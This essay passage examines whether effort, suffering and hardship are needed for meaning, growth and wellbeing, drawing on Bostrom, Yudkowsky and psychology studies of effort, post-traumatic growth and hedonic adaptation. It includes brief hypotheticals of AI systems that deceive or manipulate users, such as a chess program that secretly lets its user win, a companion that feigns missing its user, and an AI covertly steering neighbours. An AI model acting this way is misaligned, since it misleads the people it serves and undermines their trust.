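Yudkowsky imagines an AI that ensures a man has at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 and gives him the other $250. Although the AI gives him so little, his work makes no difference to the total, because the AI would have given him the whole million if it had predicted that he would do nothing. A second AI gives him $1,000,000 whatever he does and lets him keep what he earns as well.

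| He earns | Total with a top-up | Total with a flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The top-up shrinks by a dollar for every dollar he earns, while the flat gift stays the same however much he earns. The second AI helps him more and controls his life less. It may still leave him with little reason to get up in the morning, so it solves only the first of Yudkowsky's two problems.

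Yudkowsky suggests improving the background rules and leaving each person's results alone. People know that gravity has no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build better aeroplanes instead of praying for theirs to be spared. An AI could give people a kinder world with stable rules they can understand and use. A commenter objects that the improved rules might be so complicated that only an intelligent mind could run them, which would leave people living under that mind. Yudkowsky replies that complicated rules can still be predictable if people can reproduce the reasoning behind them, as they can with a judge's decisions. But he accepts that a mind much cleverer than people would be harder to predict.

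The distinction also applies to much weaker AI systems. An assistant that quietly improved every essay until it deserved a B would be like the top-up, since a student who wrote a better draft would get less help. One that gave every student the same three hints would leave the better draft ahead. For the lonely person, an AI that secretly persuaded the neighbours to be friendly would be choosing the result. If it helped the town set up a weekly dinner, it would make friendship easier but leave it to the people who came to form their own friendships.

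### When machines do everything better

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose needs human effort. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure and educating people for art, sport, conversation and hobbies instead of employment. In deep redundancy, even self-improvement loses its point. Tiny robots could exercise people's muscles while they slept, and an AI could edit a language into their brains so they wouldn't need to study it. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions a more painful example, of parents whose child would do better with an AI nanny.

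Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. According to The Independent, he proposes replacing that support with what he calls "five rings of defence": pleasure, rich experiences such as understanding physics or seeing beauty, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose, and purposes that come from other people and a shared culture.

Artificial purposes are goals that people adopt to have something to do, as in golf. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom says that the goal itself would have to limit how people reach it, since otherwise they could ask an AI to reach it for them. Purposes that come from other people can be less arbitrary. If one person wants a friend to do something herself, only the friend can satisfy that wish. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example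 of a wedding speech, which an AI might write better, though the couple would be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote it. Some traditions also last only as long as people keep them up, and a robot that performed the ritual would not be continuing the tradition.

Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or giving a life a beautiful shape, once urgent problems no longer take up their attention. He compares these values to stars, which are there all day but become visible only after sunset. This may be true, but nobody can check it while the urgent problems remain.

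Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom's book doesn't explain how to tell whether lives full of pleasure and beauty would make up for whatever meaning or purpose people lose. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which would be impossible if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom answers with a theory on which loving and appreciating the good can be enough, but Hammerton notes that he doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. These are fair criticisms of the claim that separation loses nothing, but they matter less to someone deciding whether to cure a disease. Bostrom tells Greenberg that getting rid of the bad things might be reason enough for utopia, and one can believe that without knowing exactly how much purpose is worth.

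In *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander finds some of Bostrom's proposed purposes gimmicky. For example, one person could promise to be sad unless another climbed Everest, which would give the climber somebody to save. Bostrom concedes that this is "a bit hokey" but thinks subtler versions are common.

Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could read a weightlifter's genes and training plan and predict exactly how much she would lift in two years, a competition would hold little suspense. But people get more than suspense from sport. The lifter would still have to train and lift the weight, so on Hurka's account most of the value would remain, though competitions might be much less fun to watch.

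Alexander also complains that Bostrom includes several stories in the book but sets none of them in utopia. He isn't sure he could write a utopian story himself in which an outsider would recognise the characters' lives as happy and meaningful. That is only a weak reason for doubt if Yudkowsky is right that good stories and good lives follow different rules. Alexander's favourite idea, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, is to have zones where the machines don't operate and a climber who falls can die. Alexander asks what should happen if the climber changes her mind and screams for help.

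### Where separation stops

Games can supply difficulty, but they are much worse at making people needed. Hurka concedes this about Suits's utopia. People there could perform the same tasks a farmer or a doctor does today, but if a button already provided the food and the cures, they would not be feeding or curing anyone. He thinks an achievement is more valuable when it brings about something good, which is why people admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov. He also thinks utopia could still be better on balance despite lacking this good, and he is surely right, since nobody would bring back famine to make farming more meaningful.

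One way to make someone needed is to create a new harm for them to relieve, as with Alexander's sad friend. This doesn't separate the good from the harm, because it only moves the harm from one person to another. The couple, by contrast, want their friend's own words in the wedding speech because of the friendship. They don't choose to be disappointed without them to give the friend a purpose, and they would want them even if everyone had enough to do. The thirty-member choir also needs its singers, however well a machine can sing. Many of the ways people need one another depend on who does the thing, so a better machine doesn't end them.

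But plenty of people feel needed because they do something useful that others can't. A bus driver may be proud of getting forty people to work each morning, and when the bus drives itself, an invitation to join a choir is at best a partial replacement. The lonely person's AI companion also falls short. It could tell its user every night that it had missed them, but if it would have been no worse off without the visit, the user would believe they were needed when they weren't.

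Rescue can't be separated from danger. If a wave pool would have switched itself off in time, a lifeguard who pulls a swimmer out of it has practised a rescue without saving anyone. Alexander's zones would allow real rescues, but only by bringing back the danger for people who choose it. If Hurka's comparative principle is right, the lost rescues are no reason to regret the safer pool.

Separation therefore works best when the link between the good and the harm is causal. An achievement has to be difficult, but people can often remove the danger, poverty or humiliation that came with it, as they did with sailing. When the good logically includes a real harm, as rescue and compassion for actual pain do, a substitute can at best imitate it.

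An imitation can sometimes work. The audience at *King Lear* knows that nobody on stage is suffering, and their compassion still has most of what Moore valued. A chess program that secretly let its user win would be much worse, because once the user found out, there would be no victory left to enjoy. If a substitute works only while the person is mistaken about it, it has probably supplied a feeling in place of the good. The driver might be happy with a closed track, where she could do real driving and endanger nobody else, but she would have good reason to be angry if the car gave her a disconnected steering wheel.

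A substitute can also offer something real but not what people valued. Suppose a mine closes and the town gets a climbing wall. The wall offers effort, skill and a little fear, as the mine did. But the miners may miss the wages, the friends on their shift, or knowing that their coal heated the houses they walked past on the way home.

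## Whether effort and suffering produce the goods credited to them

People who argue about whether to keep a hardship often disagree about values, but also about whether the good would disappear with the hardship, survive without it, or come from somewhere else. If the link is constitutive, meaning that the hardship is part of the good itself, as effort is part of climbing a mountain, no experiment is needed. If the link is causal, people have to look at the evidence. There is better evidence on effort than on suffering, because researchers can assign harder puzzles to half their volunteers but can't assign bereavement.

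### Effort and the feeling of meaning

Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht (*Cognition*, 2025) tested whether effort makes a task feel more meaningful in six studies with 2,883 people. In some studies, people imagined putting more or less effort into a task and said how meaningful they would find it. In others, they did the work themselves, and some were given a harder version or, in one study, wrote without ChatGPT's help. More effort consistently went with more meaning. In everyday life, people try hardest at things they already care about, so effort and meaning would go together even if effort added nothing. That explanation is much less likely when the researchers decide who works harder.

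When Campbell and Inzlicht described their early results to managers, they wrote that harder tasks give people more meaning only "up to a certain point". This fits the inverted U that Zohar and colleagues describe. Nobody has shown where the peak lies for a particular student on a particular evening, so a designer can't simply set an assistant to the right level of difficulty.

The peak probably differs between people too. *Meaningfulness of Effort* reports five studies with 3,323 people, including students and military veterans, and finds that the tendency to get meaning from effort is a stable trait. The questionnaire measures how far people agree with statements such as "When I push myself, what I'm doing feels important." Someone with a low score might lose little meaning when a machine takes over a demanding job. But the answers are self-reported, so a high score may partly reflect a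 belief that hard work is admirable.

These findings are surprising because people usually avoid effort. In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) pointed out that people and other animals tend to choose the easier of two ways to get the same thing, yet effort can also make that thing more rewarding. For example, someone who takes the lift to the second floor at work may choose to run up a hill on Saturday.

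Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025), in *Effort paradox redux*, consider three ways to resolve the paradox that people are both attracted to effort and put off by it. People may mistake pleasure in the outcome for pleasure in the effort, like a student who is delighted to have the answer and thinks the delight came from the work. Or they may seek effort only when it brings a bigger reward, in which case there is no paradox. On either view, removing the effort would lose little as long as the outcome or the reward stayed. The third possibility is that having both attitudes is useful because it keeps people from doing too little or too much. If so, a life with hardly any effort might leave people's appetite for effort unsatisfied, though perhaps games could satisfy it.

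### Effort justification

A less flattering explanation is that people rate a task as meaningful because they have already put effort into it. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people are uncomfortable when their actions don't fit their beliefs. Someone who has worked hard for something dull can get rid of the discomfort by deciding it wasn't so dull. Psychologists call this effort justification.

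*The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* describes the classic experiment, by Aronson and Mills. Women who wanted to join a discussion group first had to read aloud sexual material that was either very or mildly embarrassing. They then listened to a discussion of animal sexual behaviour that the researchers had made as boring as they could. The women who had read the more embarrassing material rated the group more highly, although the initiation had not made the discussion any better. Reading aloud was unpleasant but not hard work, so the experiment suggests that people may overvalue what they have suffered for as well as what they have worked for.

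Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, compared effort that people expect with effort they have already spent. They gave 91 people in Warsaw repeated choices between a sum of money and a mug worth 15 zloty, about $4. Some participants read that they could get the mug by climbing between 45 and 270 stairs. Others read that they already owned the mug because they had climbed that many. In one version of the task, the mug, the money and the stairs were imaginary. In the other, participants first climbed 270 steps on a machine without knowing why, then saw the mug and learned that they would receive the result of one of their choices.

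The table gives the effect of additional stairs on the chance of choosing the mug. A negative number means that more stairs made people less likely to choose it.

| | Imaginary mug and effort | Real mug and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Effort still to come | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Effort already spent | −0.06 | +0.10 |

Effort made the mug more attractive only when the task was real and the effort was in the past, and the effect was small (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.19). Everyone in the real version had climbed the same 270 steps, but they read that the mug had required 45 stairs in one set of choices and 175 in another. The mug was the same in both sets, and only the stated number of stairs differed. Participants may have valued the mug more because they were justifying their effort, or because they assumed that things that take more effort are usually better.

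The averages also hide large differences between people. Marcowski and colleagues describe each person's choices with a model in which effort adds some value and takes some away. With one set of numbers that they use as an illustration, a 15-zloty mug would be worth

15 × (1 + 2E^1.5 − 1.5E^3)

where E is the effort as a share of the 270-stair maximum. The part that adds value grows faster at first, and the part that takes value away catches up later. The mug's value therefore climbs from 15 zloty to 25 at about 206 stairs, then falls to 22.50 by the top. Nothing special has to happen at stair 206 for more effort to start making things worse.

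Value fell steadily as effort rose in 41% of the curves fitted to choices about future effort, and rose steadily in 8%. For past effort, the figures were 25% and 16%. The remaining curves, more than half in both cases, changed direction, so neither "effort adds value" nor "effort reduces value" described them. However, a model this flexible can also fit random choices. It predicted choices better than seven rival models overall but came first in only about a third of individual cases, so one person's curve is weak evidence of how that person values effort.

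Past effort can also affect whether people carry on. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, had 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online do sums to advance imaginary projects, each with a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of paying out. Participants knew that correct answers did not change these odds. Even so, they were more willing to do a sum for a project if they had already done one for it. They were also more willing to go on to a hard sum if the previous one had been hard. People only reached a second sum on projects they had agreed to start, so they may have reached it at times when they felt more like working, which could explain part of the difference. Earlier studies had failed to replicate a similar effect, in which people stuck with a product they had thought hard about choosing.

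If the finding holds up, persistence is weak evidence that a task is worth doing. A student in the third hour of a problem may keep working because the problem is fascinating or because they have already put two hours into it.

Effort justification can have good results, however. *Value through cognitive effort* reports an online study of 1,160 people in which participants did mental work to earn donations for an environmental organisation. When they later had bonus money to give away, they were more likely to give it to that organisation than to another one. They may have favoured it just because it was familiar, and the analysis was exploratory. But if working for a cause does make people more generous to it, the cause gets money regardless of why they give.

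### Other reasons effort might feel good

Effort justification can't easily explain the studies where people only imagined working hard, because they had done no work that they needed to justify. They may have been repeating a common belief about hard work, but they may also have been right that the work would mean more to them.

Winkielman and Jasko (2026) argue in *The Value of Effort in Actions and Thoughts* that effort is valuable to people to the extent that it moves them towards a goal and is about the right amount for that goal. They accept that some activities are also worth doing for their own sake. They also separate how valuable effort is to someone from how it feels at the time, since a person can find an hour's work unpleasant and still be glad to have done it. A review that Neuroscience News covered in 2026 reaches a similar conclusion, that people dislike wasted effort more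 than effort itself. It suggests that schools and employers should consider how to make tasks seem more useful to the people doing them, as well as how to make them easier.

On this account, a student who sees no point in algebra won't find it more meaningful if the teacher sets harder problems. *Measuring subjective mental effort as an aversive and enjoyable phenomenon (2025)* distinguishes the work a task requires from the work a person chooses to put in. A teacher can increase the required work by changing the worksheet, but how much work the student chooses to put in depends much more on whether the student cares.

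People may also learn to enjoy effort because it has paid off before, an effect called learned industriousness. Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues tested this with 194 people in *The pleasure of effort* (2025). People whose rewards in one mental task had depended on effort later showed more activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling after working on a second, unrewarded task. This activity is harder to fake than a rating, and the study was preregistered. But the activity came after the effort, so it may reflect a leftover expectation of reward more than any pleasure in the work. If the effect is real enjoyment, it counts slightly against leaving this enjoyment to develop on its own, because teachers could produce more of it by rewarding effort as well as correct answers.

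Attention might also produce some of the meaning that people credit to effort. Tam, van Tilburg and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning and attention intertwined*, found in experiments that paying attention to something made it more meaningful, but only if there was some meaning in it to find. Difficult tasks usually demand attention, so the two are easy to confuse. If attention is responsible, an assistant could make a problem much easier without making it less meaningful, provided the student stayed absorbed in it. If the assistant finished the problem while the student looked at their phone, the student would lose both the absorption and the meaning.

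### What a rating of meaning can show

Someone's rating of a task as meaningful is decent evidence that it felt meaningful to them. Whether that matters depends on what the feeling is supposed to be good for.

Feeling that one's activities are worthwhile may be part of a good life in itself, as the OECD suggests by including eudaimonia among its measures. If so, the feeling counts even when effort justification caused it. The women who went through the embarrassing initiation presumably did enjoy listening to the discussion slightly more, and a hedonist has no reason to discount that.

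The rating is much weaker evidence that the task was worth doing. If effort raises ratings whatever the task, people can't use a high rating to tell a good use of an evening from a bad one. If a school made students copy out every algebra problem three times before solving it, and the students then rated their homework as more meaningful, they still would not have learned more algebra. The same process can keep people in places they should leave. A student club that humiliates its new members may win their loyalty without offering them anything, and the members it treated worst may value it most.

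Ratings can't test Bradford's theory of achievement either, because she thinks effort has value whether or not the person finds it meaningful. They are also the wrong measure of learning. If spaced practice helps students remember, a test a month later will show it, even if they hated the practice.

Effort probably makes many tasks feel more meaningful, within limits. The experiments don't show that the effort had to be unpleasant, and they don't rule out that an easier task could produce the same feeling if it were just as useful and absorbing.

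### Growth after suffering

Many people who have been through something terrible say that it changed them for the better. They feel closer to their families, stronger, or more grateful for everyday life. The psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun named this post-traumatic growth, and in 1996 they published the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory to measure it. This questionnaire lists 21 good changes and asks people how much of each they have experienced as a result of their crisis.

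It is very hard to judge accurately how much a loss has changed you. To say how much closer her husband's death has brought her to her friends, a widow has to compare how close she is to them now with how close she was before he died, then decide how much of the difference his death caused. She is likely to misremember how close they were before. *From Chump to Champ* (Wilson and Ross, 2001) found that people tend to criticize their past selves, and so believe they have improved even when ratings they gave at the time show no improvement. She also has a strong reason to want to believe they have grown closer, because it is painful to think that a loss brought nothing good. Effort justification may work on suffering as it does on embarrassment. The questionnaire also offers no way to report having become more bitter.

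In *Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?*, Frazier, Tennen and colleagues (2009) surveyed a large group of students twice, about two months apart, and looked at those who had been through a traumatic event in between. How much these students said they had grown was mostly unrelated to how much their answers had changed between the two surveys. Distress tended to rise among students who believed they had grown and fall among those whose answers had improved.

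A better method is to measure people before and after an event instead of asking them how much they have changed. In *Does Growth Require Suffering?*, Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2019) combined 122 longitudinal studies, which measure the same people more than once, covering both good and bad events and 98,436 participants in all. Self-esteem, good relationships and a sense of mastery tended to increase after both kinds of event. They found no general evidence that bad events led to more growth than good ones. They also found no genuine growth in meaning or spirituality, the goods that people most often credit to suffering.

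Some of the studies had a control group of people who hadn't experienced the event. In most of these, the two groups did not differ significantly. People change with age anyway, and a man who is more confident two years after his divorce might have been just as confident if he had stayed married.

The meta-analysis leaves open that some people grow through suffering. An average can hide the difference between a person who became kinder and one who never recovered, and "bad events" ranges from losing a job to losing a child. Many of the studies also had no control group. But if people grow about as much after happy events, suffering is at most one of several causes of growth. The link in the package deal would then be causal, and a new baby or a demanding job could produce the growth credited to a serious illness.

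In defence of post-traumatic growth, Tedeschi and Calhoun say that it comes from a person's struggle to make sense of what happened and can exist alongside severe distress, so greater distress doesn't show that someone hasn't grown. Rebuilding one's beliefs may also take years, and a general scale of self-esteem might miss a change such as no longer caring about promotion. Shakespeare-Finch and Enders (2008), in *Corroborating Evidence of Posttraumatic Growth*, found that people close to trauma survivors tended to agree with the survivors' own reports of growth.

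The objection about time is fair against a two-month study but much weaker against studies that follow people for years. The agreement of friends and relatives is better evidence, but it isn't independent, because a husband who has spent a year hearing his wife say that cancer changed her priorities will probably say so himself. Even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't give anyone a reason to leave a harm in place. If growth comes from the struggle to understand, people may manage that struggle better with less pain and more company. Tedeschi and Calhoun don't claim that trauma is worth having for the sake of growth.

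Milder adversity may be different. Seery, Holman and Silver (2010), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, followed a national sample of Americans for several years and asked about the bad events in their lives. People who had been through some adversity reported better mental health and wellbeing than people who had been through either a lot or none. This looks like the inverted U for effort, and it is probably the best evidence that some hardship helps. But the hardship was not assigned at random, and people who report no adversity at all are unusual and might differ from everyone else in many other ways.

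### How to find out

An experiment on effort could have everyone make the same thing, such as a wooden stool, in the same amount of time. One group would do it the hard way. Another would use better tools, with enough interesting decisions to keep them just as absorbed. A third would also use the better tools but hear that their method was unusually difficult, as the participants in Warsaw heard different stories about one mug. The researchers would tell them the truth at the end. If the third group found the work more meaningful than the second, believing the work was hard would be enough to raise the rating. If the first group also scored higher than the third, the effort itself would probably be adding something. The researchers should ask for ratings again three months later, when the initial satisfaction has faded, and have everyone build another stool without help to see what they learned.

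It would be wrong to make people suffer for an experiment, but researchers can randomly assign relief. Suppose a clinic can give an effective treatment for chronic pain to only half the people who want it this year. It could draw lots, treat the winners now and treat the others next year. Researchers would measure everyone's relationships, patience and sense of purpose before the draw and for several years afterwards. They could also question friends who hadn't heard who won, or give participants a chance to help a stranger, so that the results didn't depend only on self-reports.

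If pain produces growth, the people who waited should end up ahead on these measures. With about 400 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. If the people who got relief early grew just as much, the pain wasn't needed. If they grew less, a third group could get early treatment along with something difficult to do, such as training as a volunteer ambulance driver, to see whether that made up the difference. Results for chronic pain may not apply to bereavement, so researchers would have to repeat the study with other kinds of suffering, such as insomnia or debt.

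## Harms people get used to, and whose judgement of them counts

A woman who has had chronic pain for ten years may say she is fairly happy, though the pain is as bad as it was at the start. Psychologists call the tendency of people's reported happiness to return towards its earlier level after a change in circumstances hedonic adaptation. If people adapted fully to everything, neither removing a harm nor losing the good tied to it would make much difference to their happiness in the long run. It would also be hard to know whether to trust the people who dread a harm or the people who live with it to judge how bad it is.

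### Lottery winners and accident victims

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared the pursuit of happiness to walking on a treadmill. They thought people judge each experience against what they are used to, so a pay rise pleases them only until it becomes normal. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) quotes Brickman and Campbell's conclusion that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood".

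A famous study seemed to support them. In 1978 Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 people who had been through neither. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group. On average, the accident victims rated their happiness above the middle of the scale.

Luhmann and Intelisano explain why many people were wrong to conclude from this that events have no lasting effect on happiness. The accident victims were a good deal less happy than the comparison group, by three quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers ordinarily vary). The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they couldn't know how happy anyone had been before. With so few winners, they could also easily have missed a real gain in happiness.

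*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) provides a much better test. It surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw and compared players whose prizes differed only by chance. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the effect showed no sign of fading. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, a million dollars would add 0.37 standard deviations. A study with 22 winners and 22 others would miss an effect of that size more than three times out of four.

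The money's estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large as its effect on life satisfaction, and Lindqvist and colleagues could not distinguish them from zero. Most of the gain in life satisfaction seems to have come from winners being more satisfied with their finances. So whether people "get used to" winning the lottery depends partly on whether researchers ask them how their lives are going or how happy they are.

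### What people adapt to

The best evidence comes from panel studies, in which researchers survey the same people every year. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), the psychologist Richard Lucas and his colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years. Those who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives and then partly recovered, but on average they never got back to their former level, even after finding new work. People who had been unemployed before didn't find it any easier the next time.

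Lucas also studied people in Germany and Britain who became disabled and stayed disabled for at least three years. According to *Adaptation To Disability* (Ta, 2019), Lucas found no evidence that their life satisfaction recovered, though their scores on a measure of psychological distress improved somewhat.

Other researchers have found more recovery. Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, followed more than 9,000 people in Understanding Society, a large British household survey, from before the onset of a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and ratings of their own health fell sharply. Satisfaction then partly recovered, and the health ratings recovered less. People seem to have become more content without believing they were well again.

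Ta used the same survey and found that after three years or more, people had regained between 20% and 80% of the satisfaction they first lost. This may be too optimistic, because Ta included only people whose satisfaction had dropped when the disability began. Some of them had probably answered the survey in a bad week and would have given a higher rating the next year anyway. When Ta divided people by their age at onset, only the youngest group showed any adaptation. Earlier estimates range from no recovery to full recovery after five or six years, depending on the survey and the statistical method.

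Researchers also disagree about other events. *Back to Baseline in Britain* (2012) draws on eighteen years of British data, and Lucas's *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* reviews the panel studies. The table compares their conclusions with those of Luhmann and Intelisano's later review.

| | Luhmann and Intelisano | *Back to Baseline in Britain* | *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* |
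|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | back to baseline within a few years | rapid and complete | – |
| Birth of a child | back to baseline within a few years | rapid and complete | – |
| Divorce | back to baseline within a few years | rapid and complete | lasting change |
| Death of a spouse | slower recovery | rapid and complete | lasting change |
| Unemployment | more permanent | incomplete | lasting change |
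| Disability | more permanent | – | lasting change |

Even the apparent agreement about marriage may be misleading. In one study that Luhmann and Intelisano describe, married people returned to the satisfaction they had reported before the wedding, but similar people who stayed single became less satisfied over the same years. Marriage may therefore have kept people more satisfied than they would otherwise have been.

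Most researchers now accept that wellbeing is fairly stable and that people adapt at least partly to many events, but that some changes last. Unemployment and serious disability are the clearest causes of lasting loss. These findings are averages, and people differ widely. In several long studies, about one person in five had a large and lasting rise or fall in life satisfaction.

A model by the economists Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein shows how someone can get completely used to a condition and still be worse off. In their model, a person's feeling at time *t* is

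u_t = c + f(X_t − A_t)

where X_t is how good the person's circumstances are, A_t is what the person is used to, and *c* is how good or bad the circumstances feel regardless of what came before. What the person is used to catches up with reality at a rate *a*:

A_t = aX_{t−1} + (1 − a)A_{t−1}

Suppose someone's circumstances fall from 0 to −8 and stay there, *a* is 0.5, and *f* leaves the difference as it is.

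| Year | Used to | Difference | Feeling if c = 0 | Feeling if c = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −8 | −8 | −11 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −7 |
| 3 | −6 | −2 | −2 | −5 |
| 4 | −7 | −1 | −1 | −4 |

The person adapts equally fast whether *c* is 0 or −3, but at 0 they end up feeling as they did before, and at −3 they never get above −3. We can't tell from the model which conditions have a negative *c*, though the panel studies suggest that unemployment does.

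Frederick and Loewenstein also allow for *f* becoming flatter, meaning the person reacts less to differences of any size. Such a person may mind bad news less but also enjoy good news less. They might get the same survey score as someone who has built a new life they enjoy.

### Why happiness isn't enough

*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) discusses what adaptation means for public policy. It describes a study of people with colostomies, whose bowels empty through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Their moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. The researchers asked the patients how many months they would give up, if they had 120 left to live, to spend the rest with normal bowels. The median answer was 18. A patient who gave that answer valued 102 months without the colostomy as highly as 120 months with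 it. In an older study of people on kidney dialysis, many would have given up more than half of their remaining years.

Experience utility is how good or bad a person's life feels as it is lived. Decision utility is how much a person values an outcome, as shown by what they would choose or give up for it. The colostomy barely lowers these patients' experience utility, yet they would give up 15% of the rest of their lives to be without it. A government that looked only at experience utility might see little reason to prevent spinal injuries, and an AI system that maximised a happiness score could make the same mistake.

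To check whether patients were more miserable than they admitted, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Half were told that the call came from the clinic that treated them. The others were told only that a university was surveying people in the area, so they had no reason to play down their illness. The two groups were equally satisfied. In another study, dialysis patients and healthy people recorded their moods at random times for a week, when prompted by a beeping device. The two groups' moods differed only slightly.

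Another possibility is that people want to avoid these conditions because they forget that they would adapt. Loewenstein and Ubel tested this by asking people to recall good and bad events in their lives and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. After this exercise, people rated life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly. But the exercise made no significant difference to how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to be rid of paraplegia, an amputation, a colostomy or chronic pain. People could apparently accept that they would be fairly happy with a disability and still be willing to sacrifice a lot to avoid it.

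Loewenstein and Ubel think this is because people reasonably care about more than their mood, including the range of feeling in their lives. Parents in one study reported being happier while shopping for groceries than while looking after their children, but few would conclude that they should have had fewer children. Raising children may lower people's average mood while making their feelings more intense and varied.

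People also want their lives to have meaning. They may work miserably for years on something that will outlast them, or want their life to make a good story, which usually includes some setbacks. In one experiment, participants read about patients who spent their last 30 days in intensive care. The participants then said how much healthy life they would give up for a better death, such as one with less pain or more say over treatment. The median answer was more than seven months for each single improvement. These answers are hard to explain if all that matters is the sum of how each moment feels.

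People also care about their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. A woman on dialysis may enjoy her week as much as her neighbour does, but she can't easily spend a month hiking in Nepal or take a job with constant travel. She may no longer want to do either and still have good reason to want the choice back.

A hedonist can reply that these people are making a mistake. If colostomy patients are about as happy as everyone else, then giving up 18 months of life to be rid of the colostomy would gain them very little happiness and lose them a lot. Loewenstein and Ubel answer that nobody is in a position to tell people that happiness is the only sensible goal. That won't persuade the hedonist, but it shows that the hedonist has to reject the considered preferences of people who know what the condition is like and have been told nothing false about the alternative.

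Loewenstein and Ubel don't trust choices on their own either. They describe an experiment in which people chose between two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the other 20% died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with one of four complications, such as a colostomy or long-lasting diarrhoea. More than 90% of people said they would prefer each complication to death, which should have made the second operation an easy choice, but most chose the first.

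They conclude that neither kind of utility is enough on its own and that the right mixture depends on the case. For personal decisions, they would tell people how others in each situation feel and let them choose on any grounds they like. For public decisions, they suggest giving a random sample of citizens the same information and plenty of time to discuss it. They admit that this is difficult, because nobody has found a way to make a healthy person appreciate what it is like to have got used to a colostomy, and even the order in which a doctor lists risks and benefits can change what a patient chooses.

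### Before or after

People often misjudge in advance how a harm will make them feel. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (2015) compares people's forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with the satisfaction they reported five years later. The people had recently married, lost a spouse, lost a job or become disabled, so they already had some experience of the change. They still made systematic errors, at least partly because they didn't foresee how far they would adapt.

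Asking people who have lived both with and without a condition may not settle how bad it is, because they can disagree. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith and colleagues, 2006) reports that people whose colostomies had been reversed put a lower value on life with one than current patients did, although both groups had lived with and without one. The former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or the current patients may have stopped noticing what they were missing.

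The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks some choices pose a deeper problem than poor forecasting. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she asks the reader to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they love it. They say you can't understand what it is like until you try, and that you will never want to go back. You now find drinking blood disgusting, but you know you wouldn't afterwards.

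Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can change a person. It can teach them something they could learn only by having it, as tasting a durian does, and it can change what they care about most. Having a first child often does both. A couple deciding whether to have one can't accurately imagine what it would be like, and if they go ahead, they may come to value things they don't care about now. It is then unclear whether they should decide by their current values or by those they would acquire. Paul suggests they ask whether they want to discover what this new life is like and who they would become.

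The couple could ask other parents or read the research, but Paul replies that an average doesn't tell them how they would respond, and that people who relied on it alone would be setting aside their own view of how they want to live. This is convincing about having children but less so about many harms. A roofer can know that paraplegia would end their career without knowing exactly what it feels like, and few people would choose to become paraplegic to find out who they would become. Paul's problem is most serious when the change brings its own goods, as with parenthood, or happens slowly. For example, a person who talks to an AI companion every night for five years may come to want different things from friends without deciding to.

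In "'I'll Be Glad I Did It' Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires" (2009), Elizabeth Harman explains why being glad of a choice afterwards doesn't settle whether it was right. She recalls deciding whether to work on the paper or go to a movie. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked and would regret it if she went to the movie. That seems to be good reasoning for working. Harman then considers a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby now. If the girl does, she will love the child and be glad she had him, since otherwise he would not exist, but it doesn't follow that she should have a baby now.

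The girl's gladness will come from her attachment to a particular child, whereas Harman had no such attachment to the movie. If the girl waits ten years, she will have a different child, love that one too and be just as glad that she waited. Someone can reasonably prefer their actual life, with the people in it, to a life that would have been better, so the preference doesn't show that the choice was right.

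A man who lost a leg at twenty and met his wife during rehabilitation may honestly say that he wouldn't undo the accident. His answer is evidence of how much he loves his wife, but very weak evidence of how bad it is to lose a leg. If he said that walking with an artificial leg had turned out not to be much of a nuisance, that would be much better evidence about the loss itself. We could also ask what he would advise a stranger who could still save their leg, because his marriage doesn't depend on the stranger's leg.

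### Preferences that follow the options

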